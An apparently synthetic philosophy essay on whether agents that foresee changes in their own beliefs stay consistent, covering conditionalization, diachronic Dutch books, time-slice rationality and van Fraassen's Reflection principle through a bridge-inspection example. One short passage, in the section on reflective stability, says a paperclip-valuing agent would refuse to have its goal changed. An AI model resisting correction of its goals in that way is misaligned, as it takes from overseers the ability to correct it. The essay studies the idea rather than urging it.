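# Reflective consistency of agents that foresee changes in their own beliefs

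## Belief change, plans and self-approval: the notions needed

An agent is reflectively consistent if, when it considers how it forms beliefs and makes decisions, it can approve of continuing to do so in the same way. This property interests philosophers and decision theorists because agents change and can often foresee the change. A doctor who has ordered a blood test knows that her confidence in her diagnosis will rise or fall when the result arrives. A man on his third glass of wine has some idea of what his judgement will be like in an hour.

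An agent can disagree with itself over time in several different ways, and it can do so in one way without the others. The following dilemma does not distinguish these ways. An agent that knows it will think differently next year can seem to be at fault now, whether its opinion will improve or not. If next year's opinion will be better, the agent seems to have no excuse for not holding it already, and if it will be worse, the agent seems to be letting its own judgement get worse.

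### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain.

The example from here on is a traveller at an old bridge. Her credence that the bridge is sound is 0.6. Crossing is worth +10 to her if it is sound and −20 if it is not, and staying put is worth 0. An inspector is due. He passes a sound bridge with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.2, and she knows both figures.

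Conditionalization is the standard rule for what she should do with the result: on learning E, adopt as the new credence in A the old credence in A given E. With $p$ for the old credences and $q$ for the new ones,

$$q(A) = p(A \mid E) = \frac{p(A \wedge E)}{p(E)}$$

where $p(E)$ must be above 0 and E must be everything she has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1. The common factor keeps their ratios as they were, which seems right, since evidence that holds in two possibilities alike gives no reason to shift from one to the other.

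Before the inspection, the traveller's credence spreads over four possibilities:

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Unsound | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A pass rules out the "Fails" column. The remaining entries sum to 0.62, so her credence that the bridge is sound becomes 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871. After a fail, it becomes 0.06/0.38, or about 0.158. She can calculate both results today, so she already knows that her credence will soon change from 0.6 to one of these two values.

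### From credences to plans

The expected utility of an act is the average worth of its outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of act $a$ in state $s$. Under orthodox decision theory, the agent should choose the act for which this number is highest. For staying it is always 0, and for crossing it is above 0 only if the traveller's credence that the bridge is sound is above 2/3.

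| When she decides | Credence that it is sound | Expected utility of crossing | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 0.6 | −2 | stay |
| After a pass | 0.871 | about +6.1 | cross |
| After a fail | 0.158 | about −15.3 | stay |

So her credence will change, and if the bridge passes, her choice of act will change too. This isn't a reversal, because the policy she rates best before the inspection already includes that change. A policy assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes it as a map from observations to actions. With two possible results and two acts, the traveller has four policies. By her credences before the inspection, "never cross" is worth 0, "always cross" −2, "cross only if it fails" −5.8, and "cross only if it passes" 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.8.

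The best policy is to cross only if the bridge passes inspection. She will follow it, because she will want to cross after a pass and stay after a fail. Her plan therefore doesn't change when her beliefs do. Her earlier answer, "stay", applied only if she had to act without an inspection.

The agreement would hold with other numbers too. The value of a policy under her present credences is a sum with one term for each result. Each term is the probability of the result times the expected utility, after that result, of the act the policy prescribes for it. For "cross only if it passes" this gives 0.62 × 6.129 + 0.38 × 0, which is again 3.8. After a pass, the later traveller picks the act with the highest expected utility. The earlier traveller wanted her to pick the same act, since multiplying each act's expected utility by 0.62 does not change which is highest.

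This assumes that what she would do after a pass has no effect on what happens after a fail. If somebody can predict her responses and acts on the prediction, the terms of the sum are no longer independent. Soares and Fallenstein remark that acting on one's updated credences is usually the best policy. The word "usually" allows for such cases, in which an updateless agent (one that picks its response by the response's value under its prior credences) acts differently.

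Few real plans are as complete as the traveller's. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, gives the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but doesn't plan his steps. He leaves those to his later self, so he needs some reason to think that his later self will reason well and still want what he wants now.

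### Different ways of being consistent

Coherence applies to an agent's credences at a single time. They are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require, for instance, that the credences in a proposition and its denial sum to 1. The Stanford entry on Bayesian epistemology describes someone with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. Her credences make it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

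An agent's credences can be coherent at each time and still not fit together over time. Suppose the traveller hears that the bridge has passed, lowers her credence that it is sound to 0.3, and raises her credence that it is not to 0.7. Her credences are coherent both before and after the news, but she has failed to conditionalize, because the drop goes against her own earlier view of what a pass would show. The size of a change has little to do with whether she has conditionalized. A fall from 0.6 to 0.158 after a fail fits her earlier credences, while a small rise from 0.6 to 0.65 after a pass does not.

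Dynamic consistency means that the later self carries out the plan the earlier self judged best. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives a more precise definition, on which any course of action the agent thinks best at some decision point must also be best from the standpoint of every earlier point, and the converse must hold wherever the agent had some chance of reaching the later point. An agent who maximizes expected utility, conditionalizes, and keeps the same attitude to risk is dynamically consistent in ordinary problems like the bridge. All three conditions matter, and one of Siniscalchi's examples shows how consistency can fail when the agent doesn't maximize expected utility.

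An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other sixty are blue and green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the player wins 1. If it isn't, she is told so and must bet on amber or blue, again for a prize of 1. She is cautious about unknown proportions, so she judges each plan by its worst expected payoff over all the mixtures she cannot rule out. Before the draw, she prefers the plan to bet on blue, because it wins on blue or green, which make up sixty of the ninety balls in every mixture. The plan to bet on amber might win on only thirty. Once she learns that the ball is not green, she switches to amber, because its chance of winning is at least 1/3, while blue's could be zero. She abandons her plan even though her tastes haven't changed and she has conditionalized on true evidence in every mixture. Whether a change in belief breaks a plan therefore depends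 partly on how the agent turns beliefs into choices.

An agent who foresees that it will break its plan may want to bind itself, that is, to fix a later action in advance. The standard case is Ulysses, who wants to sail past the Sirens unrestrained and go home, but knows that he will want to stay once he hears them sing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses his case to illustrate the main styles of planning. A naive chooser takes whichever path now looks best and ends up with the Sirens. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what he will want later, and has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser would stick to the original plan when the time came, though it is hard to see how Ulysses could, given what the song does to him. Being tied to the mast gets him home, but it is uncomfortable and undignified, and he would not have needed it if his desires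 had stayed the same. The traveller needs no such restraint. She would pay nothing for a device that forced her to cross after a pass, because she is going to do that anyway.

Ropes bind an agent from outside, but an agent can also bind itself by self-modification, an action that changes how it will later form beliefs or make decisions. Humans can do this a little. A computer program might be able to rewrite its decision procedure outright, which is why the topic has attracted artificial intelligence researchers. Whether such an agent approves of its own way of deciding has practical consequences.

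An agent may well not approve of its own way of making decisions. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that follows causal decision theory, which rates an act by what the act would cause. The agent is about to be copied and to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. After the copying, neither player's choice causes the other's, so each reasons that defecting gets it one more whatever the other does. Both defect and get 1. The agent can foresee this before it is copied. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with its copy, it will get 2, so causal decision theory itself recommends the rewriting. The agent can have coherent credences and conditionalize, and the problem still arises. It comes from how the agent works out what would happen if it acted otherwise, which the formula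 for expected utility doesn't specify.

Reflective inconsistency does not by itself make an agent irrational. Suppose a rich eccentric pays 50 to any traveller who decides about the bridge by tossing a coin, without weighing the stakes. A traveller who maximizes expected utility would do well to become a coin-tosser for the afternoon, if she could. She would be reflectively inconsistent, but hardly at fault. An agent's wish to be different counts against its way of deciding only if the situation is not rigged to reward a particular way of thinking, and people disagree about which situations are rigged.

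### Approving of oneself and insisting on oneself

Reflective consistency requires only that an agent can approve of a successor like itself. Reflective stability is a stronger requirement. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will build only a successor that thinks similarly in that regard.

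His example of the gap is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. At the bridge, a satisficer with a threshold of 0 would accept either "never cross", which is worth 0, or "cross only if it passes", which is worth 3.8. It is reflectively consistent because it can approve a successor that also satisfices, since whatever that successor picks will have an expected utility of at least 0. But it is not reflectively stable, because it can equally well approve a successor that maximizes, since 3.8 also clears the threshold. An agent that already maximizes would, other things equal, reject the satisficing successor, which might settle for 0.

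Because the definition says "in some regard", an agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. The traveller is not stable with regard to her credence of 0.6, since she does not want her later self to go on believing 0.6 after the bridge has failed. She may still be stable with regard to her prior credences taken together with the rule for updating them. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, this is the default for a Bayesian agent, which will want copies of itself to have either the same prior or a version of it updated on evidence. This gives a first reply to the dilemma about next year's opinions, at least in the plainest cases. The agent can endorse the later opinion without yet holding it, because it endorses the process by which it would reach that opinion.

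An agent's endorsement of its own beliefs or goals doesn't show that they are good. A traveller with the absurd prior that every bridge is almost certainly sound will, by the same reasoning, want successors with that prior. Arbital makes this point about goals as well as beliefs. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips would refuse to have that goal changed for the same kind of reason.

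### What an agent can foresee

The inspection is a case of learning from observation. The traveller will get new, true evidence and respond to it correctly, and she can say beforehand how each result would affect her credences.

Learning can also come from thinking alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion (the point of its orbit closest to the Sun), which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident of the theory, although he had no new data. Conditionalization has trouble accounting for this, because his credence in the old data was already 1 and conditionalizing on them again changes nothing. Coherence, strictly understood, makes the problem worse, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth, even those not yet proved. Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about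 the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. The traveller would have it if she had the builder's drawings but had not yet done the sums.

Some foreseen changes in belief are not learning. Suppose the traveller knows that by evening she will have drunk enough to feel 95 per cent sure of the bridge, whether or not it is inspected. Her future credence of 0.95 is not evidence about the bridge. Forgetting is not learning either, and it cannot happen by conditionalization, which never lowers a credence of 1. Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, one's credence in A, given that one's later credence in A will be *r*, should be *r*. This principle suits the inspection case well but seems clearly wrong for the drinking case.

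Any of these changes may also be an imposed change, one that another party causes. That party might pour the drinks, or might supply only true evidence but choose which evidence to supply. Suppose the company that collects the toll pays the inspector, and he sends word only when a bridge passes. The traveller then learns from his message that the inspector chose to report a pass. That is a different E from the one in the table, so 0.871 may no longer be the right number.

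## Whether beliefs held at different times must fit together

The traveller's credence that the bridge is sound is 0.6 today and will be 0.871 tomorrow if the bridge passes inspection. Both sides in the dispute below accept this change. They disagree about changes that her earlier credences do not support, such as the drop to 0.3 after a pass. Even with that drop, her credences are coherent at each time.

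### The argument that they need not fit

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a mismatch between beliefs held at different times is not a fault. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out his reasoning in order to answer it. Inconsistency is a fault among beliefs that a person holds at the same time. Someone who believes at noon both that a bridge is sound and that it is unsound has beliefs that cannot both be true. But one person's beliefs on Monday and on Tuesday are, in this respect, like the beliefs of two people, and a disagreement between two people does not by itself put either of them in the wrong. So someone whose Tuesday beliefs clash with her Monday beliefs need not have gone wrong on either day.

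The comparison also applies to losing money. Suppose two strangers at the bridge have credences of 0.75 and 0.65 that it is sound. A bookie sells the more confident one a ticket for $75 that returns $100 if the bridge is sound, and buys an identical ticket from the other for $65. Together the strangers lose $10 whether or not the bridge is sound, yet neither is irrational. If one person on two days is like two people, a bookie who makes the same profit by trading with her on Monday and Tuesday has not shown that she is irrational either.

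Almost everyone accepts that contradicting oneself at a single moment is a fault and that disagreeing with a stranger is not. The argument depends on how far one person on two different days is like two different people, and Hedden builds a theory on this comparison in *Time-Slice Rationality*. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden holds that what someone ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and that she should treat her beliefs about her own past and future opinions just as she treats her beliefs about other people's opinions. Sarah Moss gave the name "time-slice epistemology" to the view that a person's rationality at a time depends entirely on her mental state at that time.

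The obvious objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without any new evidence. Frank looks irrational, while physicists at a conference who disagree with one another do not. Hedden's explanation is that the conference physicists presumably have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day, so most of his opinions don't fit it. This explanation works if a body of evidence supports only one opinion. If it permits several, Frank could switch among them without ever holding one that his evidence forbids, and it would be hard to say what was wrong with him without mentioning the changes.

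One of Hedden's two main reasons for his view comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one such puzzle, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both, as one or as neither. Conditionalization ties a duplicate's credences to the woman's only if they are the same person, so anyone applying it would first have to settle whether they are. Hedden thinks we shouldn't have to, since we can tell what the duplicate should believe once we know what evidence she has.

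Hedden's other reason is that being rational means believing sensibly given one's perspective, which is one's present mental state. Suppose, for example, that a woman eating cereal is certain that she is eating cereal. Ten years later she has no memory of that breakfast and has learned nothing that bears on it. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so by that rule she should still be certain, which Hedden thinks is crazy.

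### The Dutch book for conditionalization

The best-known argument on the other side is that an agent who plans to violate conditionalization can be made to lose money for certain. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The numbers below are from Hedden, who sets out the argument in order to reject it.

A second traveller is waiting at another bridge. Her credence that it will pass inspection is 0.5, and her credence that it is sound, given that it passes, is 0.75. If she conditionalized, a pass would take her to 0.75. In fact it would take her only to 0.65, and a bookie knows this. Before the inspection he offers her bets 1 and 2, and adds a cent if she takes them. If the bridge passes, he offers her bet 3 and another cent. Her winnings and losses, in dollars, are:

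| | Passes, sound | Passes, unsound | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Bet 3 | −35 | +65 | no bet |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet looks fair to her when he offers it. Bet 1 matters only if the bridge passes, and in that case she values it at 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0. Bet 2 is an even-money bet on something she thinks is as likely as not. By the time he offers bet 3, her credence is 0.65, so she values it at −0.65 × 35 + 0.35 × 65 = 0. The extra cents make every offer slightly better than fair, so she accepts them all and ends up about $5 poorer whatever happens.

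In Bet 1, she backs the bridge at odds that match a credence of 0.75. In Bet 3, she bets against it at odds that match a credence of 0.65. After a pass, she loses $10 on these two bets whether or not the bridge is sound. Bet 2 pays her $5 after a pass and takes $5 from her after a fail, so she loses money after either result.

Briggs gives the general formula. Let $d$ be the agent's credence that she will learn E, $n$ her present credence in A given E, and $r$ the credence in A that she would actually adopt on learning E. For every dollar staked, her net gain is

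$$d(r-n)$$

With $100 staked, this is 100 × 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.75) = −5. If $r$ is higher than $n$, the bookie takes the other side of each bet. If $r$ equals $n$, she has conditionalized and he gains nothing from the bets.

The argument needs two assumptions. One is that the things she might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Suppose instead that the bridge might pass without the news reaching her, and that she would not notice the silence. She would then learn either "it passed" or nothing, and the bridge could have passed even if she learns nothing. After an unreported pass, her credence has not changed, so the bookie cannot exploit a new one with bet 3, and she gains $30 if the bridge is sound.

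The other assumption is that she cannot mistake her evidence. If she mishears a fail as a pass, bet 1 lapses, bet 2 costs her $5, and she accepts bet 3. She then loses $40 if the bridge is sound and gains $60 if it isn't, so she does not face a sure loss.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would see the trap coming and decline the first bets. Declining protects her if the bookie offers bet 3 only to people who took bets 1 and 2, but not if he will offer it to anyone at the bridge after a pass. By her present credences, bet 3 is worth −0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 65 = −10 after a pass, and there is an even chance that she will get to take it. So even if she declines bets 1 and 2, her expected loss is $5, the same as before. She would pay up to $5 today to be prevented from taking bet 3, whereas the first traveller would pay nothing to control her later choice.

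Hedden accepts the arithmetic but thinks the argument begs the question. In his view, the second traveller's earlier and later selves are like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by her own standards if she accepts her bets, whatever the other does, and each wishes the other would refuse. Two people can reach a bad joint result this way without either being irrational. We can conclude that one person is irrational when she does the same only if we already assume that her two selves owe each other something that strangers do not. Hedden grants that her selves presumably care about each other, while prisoners may not, but denies that this matters.

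I think he is right that a sure loss cannot settle the question alone.

But Christensen's comparison hides the fact that the bets exploit a rule the traveller already has today, her rule for revising her credences. The bookie has to know in advance what she would do after a pass, because the size of bet 2 depends on it. The rule is bad by her own current standards, since she now thinks that a pass would support 0.75. Hedden can answer that it is bad only because it would lead her to a credence that tomorrow's evidence doesn't support.

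### Norms on how beliefs change

Briggs rejects the comparison of a person's earlier and later selves to two different people, because inference and planning both take time. Someone adding up a long column of figures relies at each line on the total she reached at the line before, and someone making a plan relies on a later self to carry it out. If a person manages her beliefs properly, her earlier and later selves will therefore fit together better than two strangers do.

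Briggs's idea of fit still allows many changes of mind. It rules out ways of revising that lead to changes the agent now regards as senseless. Conditionalization is strict enough to do this while still letting her opinions change. For example, it allows the first traveller's large fall in confidence after a fail but forbids her smaller one after a pass.

Hedden doesn't deny that people need stable beliefs, but he expects the stability to come as a by-product. If someone's beliefs fit her evidence every day, and she remembers most of her evidence from one day to the next, her beliefs will mostly fit together as well. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that this account leaves out at least one norm, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A driver who plans a route and leaves the individual steps for later relies on her later self to fill them in.

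In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) defends norms across time by treating them as norms on processes. He argues that even if nothing in the past bears directly on what someone should believe now, there could still be rules about how she gets from one state to another. Similarly, two chess positions can each be legal although no legal move leads from one to the other. Replying in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be rational requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided that they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments.

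Treating the norms this way also answers a worry about access. If the traveller has forgotten her old credences, how can she be required to start from them? If she remembers them, why should she start from hers rather than from those of someone equally well informed? Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, replies that conditionalization describes how a state of belief should develop, and is not an instruction to look up one's old credences and revise them. The old credences matter because the development starts from them.

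Schwarz thinks our ordinary idea of a rational agent already involves time. He imagines a creature made of one-second segments from the lives of many different rational people, joined in random order. Each segment is rational on its own, but nobody would call the whole creature a rational agent.

### When earlier beliefs and present evidence conflict

The two sides mostly agree about what to believe in everyday learning, but Schwarz looks for cases where they disagree. In his main case, an inventor is confident on Monday that she is an ordinary person with a body. She sets out that day to build a duplicate of her brain and keep it alive in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. How confident should she now be that she is the one with the body?

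Her present evidence seems to support a credence of about 1/2, given three assumptions:

- Her evidence makes it very likely that there are two such brains, one in a body and one in a vat, and that she has one of them.
- If two positions in the same world are alike from the inside, her evidence is compatible with both or with neither.
- Positions in the same world that are compatible with her evidence are equally probable.

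Someone who always proportions her beliefs to her present evidence would therefore become undecided on Friday. Schwarz thinks the inventor should stay confident that she is an ordinary person, because on Monday she already knew everything she would learn by Friday, and she never thought that having a duplicate would cast doubt on this belief. He appeals to a conservative principle, which is roughly that one should not revise a belief because of information one rationally regarded beforehand as irrelevant to it.

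He adds that becoming undecided would have bad consequences that she could foresee. She would no longer be sure where she was born or whether she went to school, so her beliefs would become less accurate. On Monday, a bookie could sell her a $0.90 ticket that pays $1 if she went to school, then buy it back on Saturday for $0.60 and keep $0.30. She could also manipulate her own beliefs. If she were worried about a lump in her neck, she could have 100 duplicates made whose lumps were harmless, and then become confident that she was one of them.

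A critic might blame the loss of information, or question the assumptions about evidence. Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to escape in this way. A woman and her friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. On heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies and leaves her as she is. On tails it splits her into 99 copies and leaves Pedro alone. Either way, 100 people wake up in 100 similar rooms. She wakes and can tell that she is not a Pedro. On heads, only one room in 100 holds someone who isn't a Pedro, and on tails 99 rooms do. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in heads on her present evidence should be

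$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 0.5$$

Her credence was 0.99 before she went to sleep. She hasn't forgotten anything, and nothing prevents her from staying at 0.99, which is what Schwarz thinks she should do.

He concludes that an ideally rational agent must sometimes believe something more or less strongly than its present evidence warrants. Such an agent never loses information, so he thinks forgetting falls short of the ideal, much like having to work through a mathematical problem whose answer an ideal agent would already know. He accepts that forgetting can be rational for people with limited memories. He and Hedden could therefore agree about what the woman who forgot her breakfast should do but disagree about whether she meets the ideal.

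The weak point in Schwarz's view is the problem Hedden raised about duplicates. Schwarz says that the norms follow the process of updating, regardless of who is identical to whom, so he counts everyone who results from a split as continuing the original person's beliefs. But his verdict on the vat case requires that the duplicate brain not continue the inventor's beliefs. He admits that this isn't obvious, and suggests a version in which copies of someone else's brain are randomly changed until one happens to match the inventor's. That makes his verdict more plausible, but he still needs an account of which later states continue which earlier ones.

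### Opinion as commitment

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) connects present and future opinion differently. He no longer relies on Dutch books, and he doesn't think that rationality requires conditionalization. His position is a form of voluntarism, on which having an opinion is partly a matter of what one undertakes to do. Someone who states her credence is taking a stand, not just reporting a fact about her psychology.

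He gives the example of a man who proposes marriage to a woman. She replies that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. Everything she says may be true, but she has treated her own intention as statistical evidence, and he can no longer rely on it as a commitment.

Van Fraassen thinks that people can make the same mistake about their future beliefs. In his example, a scientist's team discovers that philosophical materialism results from a dietary deficiency, and the scientist learns that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. If he learned this about a stranger, he could predict that the stranger would become a materialist. But he should first say of himself that he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, because how he revises his opinions is up to him, unlike the greying of his hair.

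This seems to overrate willpower, since a strong enough deficiency might defeat any resolution. Van Fraassen replies that the scientist would then no longer be managing his opinions, and that what he later said would not express a genuine opinion. This reply protects the view, but it could let its defenders dismiss any awkward future belief as not really a belief. Van Fraassen concedes that there is a continuum between clear thinking and complete loss of control.

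The link between present and future opinion also has a non-factualist reading, which concerns what it means to avow a belief. On this reading, a person who accepts the link is endorsing her future self as someone who speaks for her, not treating that self as a source of evidence. It is then no objection that future selves are often unreliable. But the reading also gives her less guidance, because it limits how she can endorse her future self without telling her how likely the bridge is to hold.

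On such views, how much a foreseen change matters depends on what a belief is. Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, points out that if a belief is only a disposition, expecting to have a different disposition later is no obstacle to having this one now. He is interested in belief as the closing of a question, and he argues that to close a question one must be able to foresee it rationally staying closed. The traveller with a credence of 0.6 has not closed the question of whether the bridge is sound, so she can expect the inspector's report to change her credence without undermining anything she has settled.

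### When the change is only foreseen

On the evening before the inspection, the second traveller knows that a pass would move her credence to 0.65, although she now thinks it would support 0.75. She has not yet revised any of her beliefs, and the bridge may fail the inspection.

According to Christensen and Hedden, she has done nothing wrong so far. Her forecast is like a forecast about somebody else, and if 0.65 turns out not to fit tomorrow's evidence, she will be at fault then. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni extends this attitude from beliefs to plans, using Hedden's view to support his doubts that rationality requires dynamic consistency.

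Briggs would fault the agent for making the revision but not for expecting it, since suspecting oneself of a future lapse is self-doubt, which may be well founded. On Schwarz's stricter reading, norms across time are requirements on how an agent is built. They therefore cover what she would do in situations that never arise, so her disposition to move to 0.65 is already a defect, even if the bridge fails and she never acts on it.

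Van Fraassen would ask whether she controls the revision. If she does, she should resolve to revise in a way she can endorse, rather than predict the revision as if it were outside her control. The first traveller already revises this way. On all of these views, she is not at fault for having a credence of 0.6 tonight while expecting it to be 0.871 or 0.158 tomorrow.

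## What foreseeing a change requires of present belief

Some forecasts would be harder to defend than the first traveller's. Suppose she expected her confidence to be 0.871 if the bridge passed inspection and 0.7 if it failed. She would then expect to be more confident tomorrow whatever the inspector reported, and we could fairly ask why she wasn't more confident already. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle turns this concern into a requirement on what she believes today.

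### The principle and its weaker consequence

Write $Cr_0$ for an agent's credences now and $Cr_1$ for her credences at some later time. Reflection is the condition

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r$$

The left-hand side is her present credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be $r$. An agent who satisfies the principle treats her later self as an expert. Spohn (2023) finds this plausible when the later self has gathered evidence and is better informed, but notes that a later self may also be forgetful, tired or confused by drugs.

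If an agent doesn't know what her later credence will be, she can weight each possible value by how likely she thinks it is. When she is sure that she will have some credence or other in A, the laws of probability and Reflection together give

$$Cr_0(A) = \sum_r Cr_0(Cr_1(A)=r)\,Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A)=r) = \sum_r r\,Cr_0(Cr_1(A)=r)$$

The first step holds for any coherent agent. The second uses Reflection to replace each conditional credence with $r$. The last sum is the agent's expected later credence, so her present credence equals it if she satisfies Reflection.

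This consequence is weaker than Reflection, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a potion will set the traveller's credence that the bridge is sound to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability and regardless of the bridge's condition. Her expected later credence is 0.6, the same as her present one. But her present credence conditional on the potion setting it to 0.9 is still 0.6, so she violates Reflection, and rightly.

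### The proof for an agent who conditionalizes

Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. She is sure that she will learn which one it is and conditionalize on it. If it is $E_i$, her later credence in A will be $Cr_0(A \mid E_i)$. Her expected later credence is therefore

$$\sum_i Cr_0(E_i)\,Cr_0(A \mid E_i) = \sum_i Cr_0(A \wedge E_i) = Cr_0(A)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional credence. The second holds because every way for A to be true falls under exactly one of the $E_i$. For the bridge, the sum is

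$$0.62 \times 0.871 + 0.38 \times 0.158 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60$$

The traveller's credence that the bridge is sound and will pass inspection is 0.54, and her credence that it is sound and will fail is 0.06. She will learn from the inspection which of these possibilities to discard, but the two already add up to her present credence of 0.60 that the bridge is sound.

She also satisfies the full principle. Her credence will be 0.871 if and only if the bridge passes, so supposing that it will be 0.871 amounts to supposing that the bridge passes. Her current credence on that supposition is 0.871.

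### Foreseeing a move and foreseeing its direction

An agent can therefore consistently foresee that her credence will change, but if the change comes from learning, she cannot consistently expect her credence to rise or fall on average.

People sometimes express this by saying that one's future credences should be unpredictable, which is wrong if taken literally. The traveller could predict that her credence would still be 0.6 tomorrow if no inspection were due, and with an inspection due, she can predict that it will have changed.

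She may even be able to predict the direction of the change with some confidence. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that another bridge is sound, and is about to watch a loaded wagon cross it. A sound bridge will certainly hold, and an unsound one will collapse with probability 0.8. The chance that the bridge holds is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If it holds, her credence will rise to 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978, and if it collapses, her credence will fall to 0. She is 92 per cent sure that she will soon be more confident, and could reasonably bet on it. But the rise would be only about 0.078 and the fall would be 0.9, so they balance when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.92 × 0.078 and 0.08 × 0.9 are both about 0.072.

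What she can predict also depends on what she now believes. If the builder of the first bridge knows that it is sound, he expects the inspection to raise her confidence to about 0.80 (0.9 × 0.871 + 0.1 × 0.158). She agrees that she should expect this if the bridge is sound, but if it is unsound, she should expect to end up at about 0.30. Since she doesn't know which it is, she weights the two figures by her current probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and gets 0.60, which is her present confidence. Someone who is fairly confident of a hypothesis can thus expect the evidence to favour it if she is right, without expecting the evidence to favour it overall.

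### The Dutch book for Reflection

Reflection is supposed to apply to any foreseen change, including those that do not come from conditionalizing. Van Fraassen's original argument for it was a Dutch book. He later illustrated the basic pattern with a boy who trades toys. The boy now values one block as much as three marbles, and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He will sell three marbles for one block today and buy them back next year for nine blocks. This leaves him with his original marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen considers the reply that the boy had a year's use of the extra block. But if that use was worth something to him, he was not indifferent to the first trade, and the story assumes that he was.

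The same thing can happen with credences. Suppose the traveller has credence 0.60 today that the bridge is sound, and is sure that a night of drinking will raise it to 0.95 by tomorrow. A ticket pays 1 if the bridge is sound and nothing if it isn't, so she thinks 0.60 is a fair price for it today and will think 0.95 is fair tomorrow. A bookie buys a ticket from her for 0.60 today and sells it back to her for 0.95 tomorrow.

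| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Buys it back at 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| Total | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The bookie can do this to anyone whose present credence differs from a later credence that she is sure she will have. If she is unsure, he needs a more elaborate scheme, which Briggs sets out and which has the same form as Lewis's book against people who don't conditionalize. Suppose the traveller thinks there is an even chance that she will drink and reach 0.95, and her present credence conditional on doing so is still 0.60. She sells the ticket at 0.60 on terms that cancel the sale unless her later credence is 0.95. She also accepts a side bet that pays her 0.175 if she reaches 0.95 and costs her 0.175 if she doesn't. If she reaches 0.95, she buys the ticket back at that price. She has a net loss of 0.175 whether she drinks or not.

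Levi and Maher's objection, that an agent would foresee the trap and decline the first bet, applies here too. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, compares the second trade to a tax. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain may still refuse an even-money bet on rain if she would have to pay tax on her winnings. Her refusal doesn't show that she has misjudged the chance of rain.

*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) replies that the bookie can make his last offer anyway. Skyrms makes this argument about people who fail to conditionalize, but it also applies to the ticket. The traveller will buy a ticket at 0.95 tomorrow even if she refuses to sell one today, and by her present credences that purchase is worth 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.95 = −0.35. Refusing therefore replaces a certain loss of 0.35 with a gamble that has the same expected loss. If the bookie adds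 a small bonus to each trade, she will prefer the certain loss, because it earns her two bonuses instead of one. If he shares her present credence and stays sober, he will be glad to make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, because he will be selling for 0.95 a ticket he thinks is worth 0.60.

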